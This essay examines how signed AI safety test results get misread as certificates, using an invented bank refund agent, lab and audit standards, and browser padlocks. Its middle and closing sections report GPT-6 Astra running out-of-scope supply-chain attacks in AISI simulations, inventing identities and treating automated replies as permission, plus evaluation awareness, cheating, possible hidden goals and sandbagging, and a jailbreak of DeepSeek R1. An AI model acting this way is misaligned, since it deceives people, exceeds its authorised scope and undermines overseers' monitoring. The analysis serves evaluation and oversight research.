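| Filter | Blocks harmful replies | The developer loosens it after complaints about false alarms |
| System prompt | Contains the bank's standing instructions | An employee deletes the rule about checking for earlier refunds |
| Tools | Look up accounts and pay refunds | The agent gains the power to change a customer's address |
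| Routing | Decides which model answers which email | Short emails go to a cheaper model |
| Monitoring | Alerts staff to unusual patterns | Nobody reads the alerts at weekends |

In its account of preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it tries to prevent the use of its models for hacking by combining refusals trained into the model with classifiers that monitor the whole system, detection after the fact, and action against the people responsible. A hash of the weights would cover only the trained refusals.

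The filter in the running example helped to produce the score of zero, but nobody can tell from the record how much it helped. The rate at which harmful answers reach the user is the product of two others:

harm that gets through = harm the model writes × share the filter misses

If the model writes harmful answers to 10 percent of requests and the filter misses 5 percent of those answers, users receive harmful answers to 0.5 percent of requests. A different model might write harmful answers to only 0.5 percent of requests, with a filter that catches none of them. Either system has about an 8 percent chance of scoring zero on a test with 500 requests. Without the filters, the first model would give users harmful answers 20 times as often as the second.

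The weights the bank downloads don't include the filter. Unless the bank obtains the filter separately, it will be running a system that the developer never tested. And a filter that looks for dangerous instructions isn't designed to block a polite message confirming a $120 payment to a fraudster.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers switched off

Some testers deliberately remove safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 28 September 2026) reports tests that AISI ran before the model's public release. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI built to block such activity, to measure what Astra would attempt if nothing intervened. AISI had asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated everything around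 Astra, so its actions had no real-world effect.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

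These results are good evidence of what the model attempts in simulated hacking exercises without its classifiers, compared with two older models. They don't show how often the public product would complete such an attack, because the runs didn't measure how often the product's standard safeguards, which are meant to stop it, succeed. The 29 percent figure is therefore not the rate at which the public product carries out attacks in hacking exercises, and the results don't show that the safeguards passed AISI's test.

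AISI considers simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, the main limitation. It thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI was looking for behaviour that had already caused real incidents, so 29.2 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. In AISI's test, however, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be correct, because everyday programming gives a model fewer opportunities to attack than a hacking exercise does. A signed statement that Astra is "better aligned than its predecessor" would therefore need to specify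 the tasks.

The most relevant results for the bank are OpenAI's comparisons of Astra with an older model, Sol. OpenAI found Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection and significantly less likely to take damaging actions such as unauthorised transactions. But these comparisons don't show whether Astra meets the bank's limit of 1 in 100,000. If Sol made an unauthorised payment in 1 of 100 tasks and Astra in 1 of 1,000, Astra would be better than Sol, but its rate would still be 100 times the limit.

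AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented readers with the same difficulty in December. It covers attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and it cautioned that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. The network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

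OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The test therefore differed from an attack with the public product in model version, safeguards and defenders.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. His advice is reasonable because some attackers will not face the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights or gets past the classifiers has a system much closer to the one AISI tested than to the public product.

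### Safe parts in an unsafe assembly

A claim that names every part of a system can still be wrong if it rests on separate tests of the parts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified unit as enough to judge the whole, and gives testing a component in isolation as its example. The paper is about AI companies, but a bank can make the same mistake.

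Suppose the bank tests three parts of its agent and all three pass: the model approves a refund only if the account shows a matching charge, the payment tool never pays more than $200 at once, and the filter blocks abusive replies. But the agent treats each email as a new conversation, and the account records don't show a refund until the next morning. A customer with a genuine duplicate charge of $180 sends 30 emails before midnight and receives $5,400. The bank loses $5,220 even though each part worked as its test required.

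Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, so even rigorous tests of models and systems are not enough on their own. In the bank, governance could include having an employee review every refund above $100. If a manager tells staff to approve refunds in bulk, the bank loses this protection, and no test of the model would detect the change. Hardware matters too, because a technician with access to the server could switch off the filter.

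Configuration drift is the gradual change of a system's settings after an assessment. Brundage and colleagues list it among the fast-changing things that auditors should monitor automatically. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust the model and surrounding software and users change their behaviour.

The bank's agent might change gradually. In July an employee shortens the system prompt to save money. In August the developer updates its filter. In September the bank raises the limit per refund from $200 to $500 to reduce waits for customers with larger claims. Each change may seem too minor for a new assessment, and H stays the same. But the safety claim specified the $200 limit, so by September it describes a system the bank no longer runs.

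Such changes accumulate quickly. Suppose the agent depends on ten settings outside H, and each has a 2 percent chance of changing each week. After four weeks, the probability that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions and conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Someone has to decide which assumptions are key. A new refund limit clearly matters, unlike a new logo, but even a small edit to the system prompt can change which refunds the agent approves, and the bank may not find out until it tests the agent again.

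### Quantised, fine-tuned and merged copies

Other changes alter the weights. Engineers quantise a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run, and they merge models by combining their weights into one set. Like fine-tuning, both methods normally produce files with a new hash. The developer's measurement is still true of H, but it isn't a measurement of the new copy.

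In the enclave experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quantised to 4-bit weights scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, while the unquantised model scored 58.9 percent. With 500 questions, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 7.5 points. But the two runs also differed in context size, the amount of text the model can take into account, so quantising may not explain the whole gap. The quantised copy scored between 48.6 and 52.6 percent in three set-ups.

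The quantised copy gave toxic replies 2.4 percent of the time and the original 2.6 percent, or about 12 and 13 replies out of 500. A test of this size would probably have missed an increase of one percentage point in the true rate from quantising.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could serve the original model and treat the audit of its quantised copy as a valid approximation. The attested link between the two hashes proves where the copy came from, but not that the two models behave alike. The approximation is least reliable for dangerous abilities, because a quantised copy may be weaker than the original. If the copy falls just below a danger threshold, the original might exceed it.

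Fine-tuning can do more damage to safeguards. AISI found in its trends report that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal training from models whose weights are available, and that users can disable separate filters. Developers have therefore looked for protections that are harder to remove, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this method was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but might not withstand fine-tuning. A developer could sign an accurate record that such a model lacked a dangerous ability, and someone else might then restore the ability with further training.

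The bank might fine-tune the model on past emails to make it sound like the bank's staff, without wanting to remove any safeguards. If those emails include many approved refunds and few rejected ones, the model may learn to approve too many refunds. It could also become less resistant to harmful requests, because nothing in the new training data rewards refusing them.

Sometimes fine-tuning doesn't change the hash. Engineers often store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, and load it with the original weights. If H covers only the original file, a check of H will succeed although the model now behaves differently.

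Merging two safe models does not always produce a safe one, as a very simple network shows. The network multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, so its output is a·b·x, and an output of zero counts as harmless. One model has the weights a = 1 and b = 0, and the other has a = 0 and b = 1, so both always output zero. Averaging their weights gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and the merged model outputs 0.25x. Real language models have billions of weights and far more complicated formulas. A merged model may well be as safe as the two original models, but somebody has to test it to find out.

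### Carrying a safety claim over to a changed model

Developers can't repeat every test after every small change, so they often argue that a safety claim still applies to the changed model. This argument is convincing if, for example, converting the files to a different format changed the hash but none of the weights. It is much weaker after fine-tuning, even if the training was brief.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a rule for arguments of this kind. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets them treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a specific systemic risk, such as helping someone make biological weapons. The conditions are roughly these:

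- The company can't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the company can skip the independent external evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk.

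This is more careful than assuming that a new version is as safe as the last one. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, and a better score on a dangerous ability counts against the new model. But benchmarks of ability can't detect the loss of a safeguard. A fine-tuned copy that no longer refuses harmful requests might score as high as the original on a biology exam. The third condition has to cover this case, and it depends on what the company knows and can foresee. A company that never tests the copy's refusals may not learn that they have weakened, though AISI's findings at least make the danger foreseeable.

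The rule wouldn't cover the bank's concern, because wrongful refunds aren't a systemic risk as the code defines it. A lightweight test wouldn't be enough for the bank anyway. Even if a fine-tuned agent handled 1,000 emails without a wrongful refund, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3 percent, 300 times the bank's limit.

The bank could do better by running the old and new versions of its agent on the same 300,000 stored emails and comparing their refund decisions. If they disagreed on 200 emails, employees would need to check only those 200 to see whether the new version was worse. The result would be as good as the evidence for the old version but, like any test on stored emails, would not cover fraudsters who adapt to the new version.

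## Do readers mistake test results for safety certificates?

The managers who decide whether the bank uses the agent may never see the developer's signed record. They are more likely to see a line on a website, a green tick from an automated check or a colleague's summary. Any of these may leave out test conditions such as the filter and the single attempt per request.

No published study seems to have shown people signed AI test results and recorded what they concluded, or counted how often automated checks treat a score as a verdict on safety. So far there has been little to study, because the evaluation services that Ansari examined don't sign their results. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, and even they often didn't know whether or how others used their benchmarks.

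The closest research is on labels. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a user study of how labels for AI models, similar to the EU's energy labels, and the authority behind them affect trust. Those labels were meant to explain trade-offs between models, not to certify safety. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) examined labels on AI-generated images in news posts. These labels indicate only how an image was made, but participants used their presence or absence to judge whether the post's claim was true, even when the label was wrong.

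The rest of the evidence is also indirect. It comes from academic papers, interviews and certificates for other products.

### What abstracts leave out

The largest study of missing details is *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor. They collected 112,303 records of publications from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords such as "ChatGPT". Of these, 18,574 described tests of a named language model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law or programming. They used a language model to classify, from the titles and abstracts, whether each conclusion was about the tested model or about AI in general. They also coded a sample themselves and used it to correct for classification errors.

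An estimated 52.5 percent of the abstracts, give or take about 5 points, draw conclusions about "AI" as a class. The odds of such a conclusion rose by 23 percent a year.

The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, though someone who reads about "AI" will probably think of current systems. The gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known index score.

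Papers often omit the model's settings too. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this off. Only 23 of 1,044 abstracts (2.2 percent) and 111 of 524 full texts (21.2 percent) on such models disclosed whether reasoning was on. The two samples contain different papers, so the difference doesn't measure how much information the abstracts left out. But a reader who looks up the full paper usually won't find the setting there either. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts reported every setting that applied to the model.

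Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

*Frontier Lag* is about academic papers, not attestations, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not test readers. Abstracts have to be short, so omitting a setting from one isn't necessarily a mistake. A format for signed records could require every setting, which would help people who opened the record but not those who read only a summary.

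### How the invented record could become a certificate

The developer's record could lose its details in a few ordinary steps. All the wording in this table is invented.

| Text | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Model H gave 0 harmful answers to 500 harmful requests in English, asked once each, without tools and behind the output filter | How the developer chose the requests and scored the answers |
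| Developer's website | "No harmful answers in safety testing" | The number of requests, the language, the single attempt, the lack of tools and the filter |
| Bank's automated check | Safety evaluation: PASS | The score and the subject of the test |
| Memo to the bank's managers | "The model has a signed safety certificate" | The fact that the developer signed only a test result |

The signature covers only the first row, but the memo uses it to support a different claim, which can happen without anyone in the chain lying.

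The automated check removes the most information. Suppose the bank's rule admits any model with at most five harmful answers. Results of 0 out of 500 and 5 out of 500 both produce "PASS", and so does 0 out of 25 if the rule ignores the number of requests. Any misunderstanding comes from the employee who wrote the rule, decided what to compare and called the result a safety evaluation.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) warns that people may copy a fixed threshold into a new domain without validating it, and that passing a safety gate may create false assurance. For example, the bank could have set its limit of five for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, then reused it for the refund agent. Software can at least make a decision traceable to its evidence. *EIO-Agents* (2026) describes a tool that derives a release decision from an evaluation record by fixed rules and has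 a command for tracing the decision back, though this helps only readers who use the command.

The name of a test can mislead as well, because people often name tests after what they hope to measure. R-Judge is a benchmark of 571 records that a model has to classify as safe or unsafe. As *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. F1 combines two rates, the share of unsafe records that the model catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, the program that always warns catches all of them and is right in a fraction π of its warnings, so

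F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this gives 0.690. A developer could accurately sign that score and call it a safety benchmark result. Even a genuine high score would show that the model recognises unsafe behaviour in a record, but wouldn't guarantee that the model behaves safely.

Averages also hide differences between models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares 26 small language models on five sets of safety tests, some of which score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for ambiguous answers. A model whose answers are all ambiguous averages 0.5, as does a model with half safe and half unsafe answers. The paper describes rankings from tests with many ambiguous answers as unreliable.

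An evaluator's reputation may also lead readers to trust a claim that the evaluator never made. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, so a company could truthfully advertise a product as "built on a model tested by Apollo Research". Many readers would take this for approval, although Apollo declined to draw any conclusion.

### From "score R" to "compliant"

Careful technical writers also present test results as proof of compliance. The abstract of *Attestable Audits*, the enclave paper by Schnabl and colleagues, says users can verify that they are interacting with "a compliant AI model". The protocol proves only that a model with a certain hash obtained a certain result on a certain test. It does not check whether that result meets a legal or other requirement. A model that gave toxic replies to every prompt would still receive a valid attestation, with a toxicity score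 of 100 percent.

The word "compliant" would be accurate if a regulator had set a limit for R and the user checked R against it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test in advance, so they could also agree on a limit. Elsewhere the paper describes a successful check more exactly, as confirming that a reply comes from "the audited model with score R".

The same paper's list of common "AI safety benchmarks" includes MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending to a short description) and XSum (summarizing news articles). These measure useful abilities, but a high score on any of them is weak evidence of safety. If the bank required "an attested score on a safety benchmark", a developer could satisfy the rule with its MMLU score.

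*AusClinBench* (2026) tests how well models know Australian clinical rules. Without access to the text of the rules, the models scored between 51.5 and 92.7 percent. The paper suggests that such tests could be a first step towards comparing the safety of models in medical software, but cautions that its results are not evidence about any product built on a model. Someone selling the highest-scoring model has an obvious reason to quote the suggestion without the caution.

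### A bad score as proof of danger

Readers can also conclude too much from a bad result. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. They had applied an automated jailbreak to 50 harmful requests picked at random from HarmBench, and all 50 got past R1's safeguards. *Wired* reported this under the headline "DeepSeek's Safety Guardrails Failed Every Test Researchers Threw at Its AI Chatbot", although the researchers had used only one method of attack on those 50 requests.

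The attack succeeded against R1 in all 50 trials, so the 95 percent lower bound on its success rate for similar requests is about 94 percent (0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.94). This is strong evidence that R1 is vulnerable to this attack, but the result was less exceptional than the headline implied. The same attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4o, though only 26 percent against OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 and Llama differed by two requests, which could easily be chance.

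The researchers measured whether R1 answered, not how much harm the answers would enable. A criminal gains little from instructions that are wrong or easy to find with a search engine. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so a determined criminal could have removed the refusals even if R1 had resisted this attack.

If the developer's model had such a result, the bank should worry that fraudsters might manipulate it by email, and test for that. But the bank shouldn't conclude that the refund agent would fail in the same way, because an agent that can only approve a refund, reject it or pass it to an employee can't send anyone instructions for making a weapon.

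### The browser padlock

Web browsers provide much better evidence of how people interpret security symbols. For decades, they showed a padlock when a site used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and prevents outsiders from altering the data in transit. The padlock doesn't show that the site's owner is honest, just as a signature on a test record doesn't show that the model is safe.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States for Google. Each saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral "tune" icon that looks like a pair of sliders, or no icon. At the end, the respondents ticked what they thought the padlock meant. Only 11 percent ticked the secure connection and nothing else. Another 59 percent expected further protection as well, and 30 percent expected other things but not a secure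 connection.

With the padlock, 74 percent would probably have continued with their order, compared with 53 percent with the tune icon and 50 percent with no icon. Most respondents didn't mention the padlock when explaining how they judged the shop. Among those who did, 88 percent of the people who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it.

Extra information didn't necessarily correct the mistake. Survey respondents also saw the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, which described the connection as secure. They then became more confident in the shop, although the panel contained little about whether the shop was honest. Adding accurate technical details to an AI test record might have a similar effect on readers who can't interpret them.

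Google redesigned the padlock in 2016 because users misunderstood it, and by 2023 the Chrome team wanted to replace it. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), over 95 percent of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, as did nearly all phishing sites, so the padlock no longer helped much in telling sites apart. The FBI had warned in 2019 that people shouldn't trust a website just because of its lock icon, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. Chrome planned to switch to the tune icon in September 2023.

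Differences in the readers and the signs weaken the comparison with AI. The respondents were ordinary users judging an imaginary purchase, and the survey may have drawn their attention to the padlock. A bank reading an AI test record has more time and expertise. The record also contains words and numbers from which a careful reader can learn its limits, while the padlock is only an icon. But a signed AI score may be harder to interpret in one respect, because its meaning changes with each test, while the padlock always meant the same thing.

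### Seals that untrustworthy websites bought

Some websites used to display seals from organisations such as TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, asked whether a seal was a good reason to trust a site. That requires honest sites to obtain it more often than dishonest ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

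Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. The programs entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail it received. They also installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* covered more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest, so the seal should have made shoppers more suspicious of a site.

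Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. If a certificate is easy to get, the sites that most need to look honest have the strongest reason to apply. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared to have some positive value.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that on average 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. TRUSTe's standards covered informed choice about personal data, while SiteAdvisor looked for things such as junk mail and spyware. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged that a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for certification. A seal could therefore be accurate about a site's privacy policies even if the site bothered customers in ways they thought the seal ruled out.

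Edelman measured websites, not what their visitors believed, so we can't tell from his numbers how many people misread the seals. Unlike these websites, AI developers can attach a signed score to a particular model, and a buyer can sometimes repeat part of the test. The selection effect would disappear if every developer had to publish results from the same test. But while developers can choose which results to sign, signed scores may attract developers with the most to hide.

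### The certificate for Windows 2000

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at level 4 of 7 under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The levels describe how thoroughly the evaluators checked a product against its stated requirements, but many people would take a higher level to mean a more secure product.

Those requirements came from a separate document, the Controlled Access Protection Profile. It assumed well-managed, non-hostile users who needed protection against accidental or casual attempts to break in. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, argued that this meant a customer who relied on the certificate shouldn't connect the computer to the internet or use it for email.

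In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It showed how little protection a typical customer, whose computer was online, could expect from the certificate. It didn't prove the certificate false, because the worm's author was outside the threat model.

Shapiro's essay shows that one expert expected people to misread the Windows certificate, but it doesn't show how many did. The comparison also makes AI testing look better than it is in one respect. Anyone could look up the assumptions behind the Windows certificate, and evaluators had examined design documents as well as testing the product. Many AI scores come without a threat model, and testers often see only the model's answers.

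### Whether professional buyers know better

A bank's specialists may understand that a score isn't a guarantee, even if online shoppers don't. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found good support for this objection. They interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, three on policy and eight in research.

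All the participants used scores to compare models, but those in product and policy work often considered scores insufficient for important decisions. One software developer had never seen anyone decide for or against a launch because of a benchmark. Bad scores were more likely to rule a model out than good scores were to get it approved. The industry participants Li and colleagues interviewed likewise relied on user logs, user feedback and attacks by their own testers instead of published benchmarks.

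This is reasonable evidence that people who work closely with benchmarks distrust them, but weaker evidence about buyers. Hardy and colleagues recruited through professional networks and social media, and nobody in their sample had a purchasing job title. One participant reported getting "very nervous" when people called a model launchable because of a benchmark, which suggests that some colleagues do make the mistake. In the study by Li and colleagues, one participant thought the main consequence of a good safety score was that a company could say "oh, my product is okay". Another feared that such scores give developers a false sense of safety.

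Even when an expert understands a test result, people who rely on it later may not. The bank's engineer may know exactly what 0 out of 500 means and still write a rule that outputs "PASS", intending it as the first of several checks. A manager who approves the agent six months later may see only "PASS" and assume that someone else did the other checks.

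## Who can sign a safety claim, and on what evidence?

The bank's manager assumed that somebody had judged the agent safe, but the developer had only signed a count of harmful answers. Accountants have long dealt with this kind of confusion. Their rules distinguish between reporting the results of a check and giving an opinion on what the results mean, and the signer has different duties for each.

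### Findings without an opinion

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant carries out a list of checks agreed with the client and reports the findings. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for this work in its *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). Under it, the accountant gives no opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions. The checks don't have to concern money. IAASB's examples include greenhouse gas emissions and lottery draws, and the checks could also cover an AI model's harmful answers.

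The accountant's report must state that the accountant makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, that the work was not an assurance engagement, and that further procedures might have turned up other matters. It must also state its purpose and warn that it may not be suitable for any other. The IAASB lists "we certify" and "we verify" among the phrases that may mislead readers, because they imply an opinion.

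Accountants must also refuse a job if they know that the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, for instance because the client picked them to bias readers. Suppose the bank asked an accountant to repeat the developer's 500 requests to find out whether the agent would pay wrongful refunds. An accountant who realised that none of the requests concerned refunds would have to decline. A signing tool does not stop the developer from signing the same result for the same purpose.

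Findings must be objective enough that different practitioners can expect equivalent results from the same procedures, which is harder to achieve with AI models. In the enclave experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, the same compressed model gave toxic replies at different rates in different set-ups. An accountant would have to agree with the client beforehand on how much results can vary and still count as equivalent.

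Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board warns that an agreed-upon procedures engagement "may be misunderstood as providing assurance". The same kind of professional does the work and may run the same checks as in an assurance engagement, but doesn't judge whether the evidence is enough to support a conclusion. The board therefore lets accountants take on such work only if the report's users don't need assurance.

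In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides how much evidence the conclusion requires, gathers it and signs the conclusion. Accountants offer two levels of assurance. Limited assurance takes less work, and the practitioner reports that they found nothing wrong. For reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary company audit, the practitioner gives a positive opinion, but not a guarantee. For the bank's agent, the three kinds of report might read as follows.

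| Engagement | Invented wording | Who judges whether the evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We ran the agent on 500 stored emails, compared its decisions with the bank's records and found no wrongful refund." | The reader |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing came to our attention that leads us to believe that the agent exceeds the limit of 1 wrongful refund per 100,000 emails." | The practitioner, after limited work |
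| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the agent stays below the limit of 1 wrongful refund per 100,000 emails." | The practitioner, after extensive work |

The second sentence is worth more than the bare finding only if the practitioner did enough work to have a fair chance of noticing a problem. A manager would probably find it more reassuring because it mentions the bank's limit, but someone who had looked at only 500 emails could also truthfully write that nothing had come to light.

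### Results, conformity and opinions in laboratories

Testing laboratories make a similar distinction under ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the international standard for their work. A laboratory can report a result, declare that the result conforms to a specification, or offer an opinion on what it means. The report must state that the results apply only to the items tested. A declaration of conformity must name the specification and the decision rule, which sets out how the laboratory allows for measurement uncertainty. Only authorised staff may release opinions, and the laboratory must label them as opinions and record their basis.

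A decision rule can determine whether an AI score passes. Suppose a buyer's specification allows harmful answers to at most 0.5 percent of similar requests. Under the simplest rule, the tester compares the score itself with the limit, so the developer's 0 out of 500 conforms. A stricter rule allows for uncertainty:

upper bound on the failure rate ≤ limit

The 95 percent upper bound for 0 out of 500 is about 0.6 percent, so the same score doesn't conform under this rule. A reader who sees only "PASS" can't tell which rule the tester used.

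Many laboratories only have to check that a product conforms to a specification, because a committee of experts has already set the limits, such as how hot the handle of a kettle may get. The bank has no comparable specification for a refund agent, so somebody has to judge what the agent must withstand before anyone can declare that it conforms.

### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

AI evaluators have started to publish opinions as well as scores. In August 2025 METR evaluated whether OpenAI's GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR found many cases of cheating this way, and the review helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

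This evidence could mislead a reviewer if the developer had trained the model to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, because the reviewer would find nothing suspicious there. The developer knows how it trained the model, but outsiders can't easily tell from the model's answers.

METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR said the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. More test scores could not have provided this confidence as easily, because the trustworthiness of the scores was itself in doubt.

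METR drew the conclusion, but it relied partly on what OpenAI told it. A third-party safety claim can therefore rest on the developer's own assertions, and a reader who sees only the third party's name may think that it checked everything itself. The practice continued in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI gave METR (2026) updated answers to a questionnaire on risk.

### Anthropic's risk claim for Claude Opus 4.6

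Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* concludes that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions the model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

This is nearly a complete safety claim. Anthropic names the model, describes how its own staff and others use it, and lists safeguards such as monitoring internal use. The threat model covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes harm in which people's bad intentions are central. Only the level of risk is vague, because Anthropic expresses it in words rather than numbers. The bank couldn't use the claim for its refund agent, because the threat model doesn't cover fraudsters.

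Anthropic supports the conclusion with four narrower claims and considers none of the first three enough on its own to rule out dangerous goals. "Dangerous goals" here are goals that a model pursues consistently in different situations and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. METR received an unredacted copy of the argument and judged each claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which is the source of the verdicts below.

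| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agree |
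| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree |

METR accepted that the assessment had found nothing, but was uncertain about the next claim, that this was evidence that there was nothing to find. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

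METR's other main objection was to the evidence for a limit on what the model can do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch new dangerous abilities.

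METR could doubt a premise and still accept the conclusion because a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong. In simplified form,

risk = P(dangerous goals) × P(the assessment misses them) × P(catastrophe despite the safeguards)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With invented values of 2, 10 and 5 percent, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If the assessment missed dangerous goals half the time, the risk would be 1 in 2,000. Anthropic could call either risk "very low", so a reader can't tell from the phrase how much METR's doubt should matter. The third value may also need to be higher, because a model that can hide its goals from testers is probably better at evading monitoring.

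By the time of METR's review, people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion. Nobody who signed a safety claim before the release could have used this evidence.

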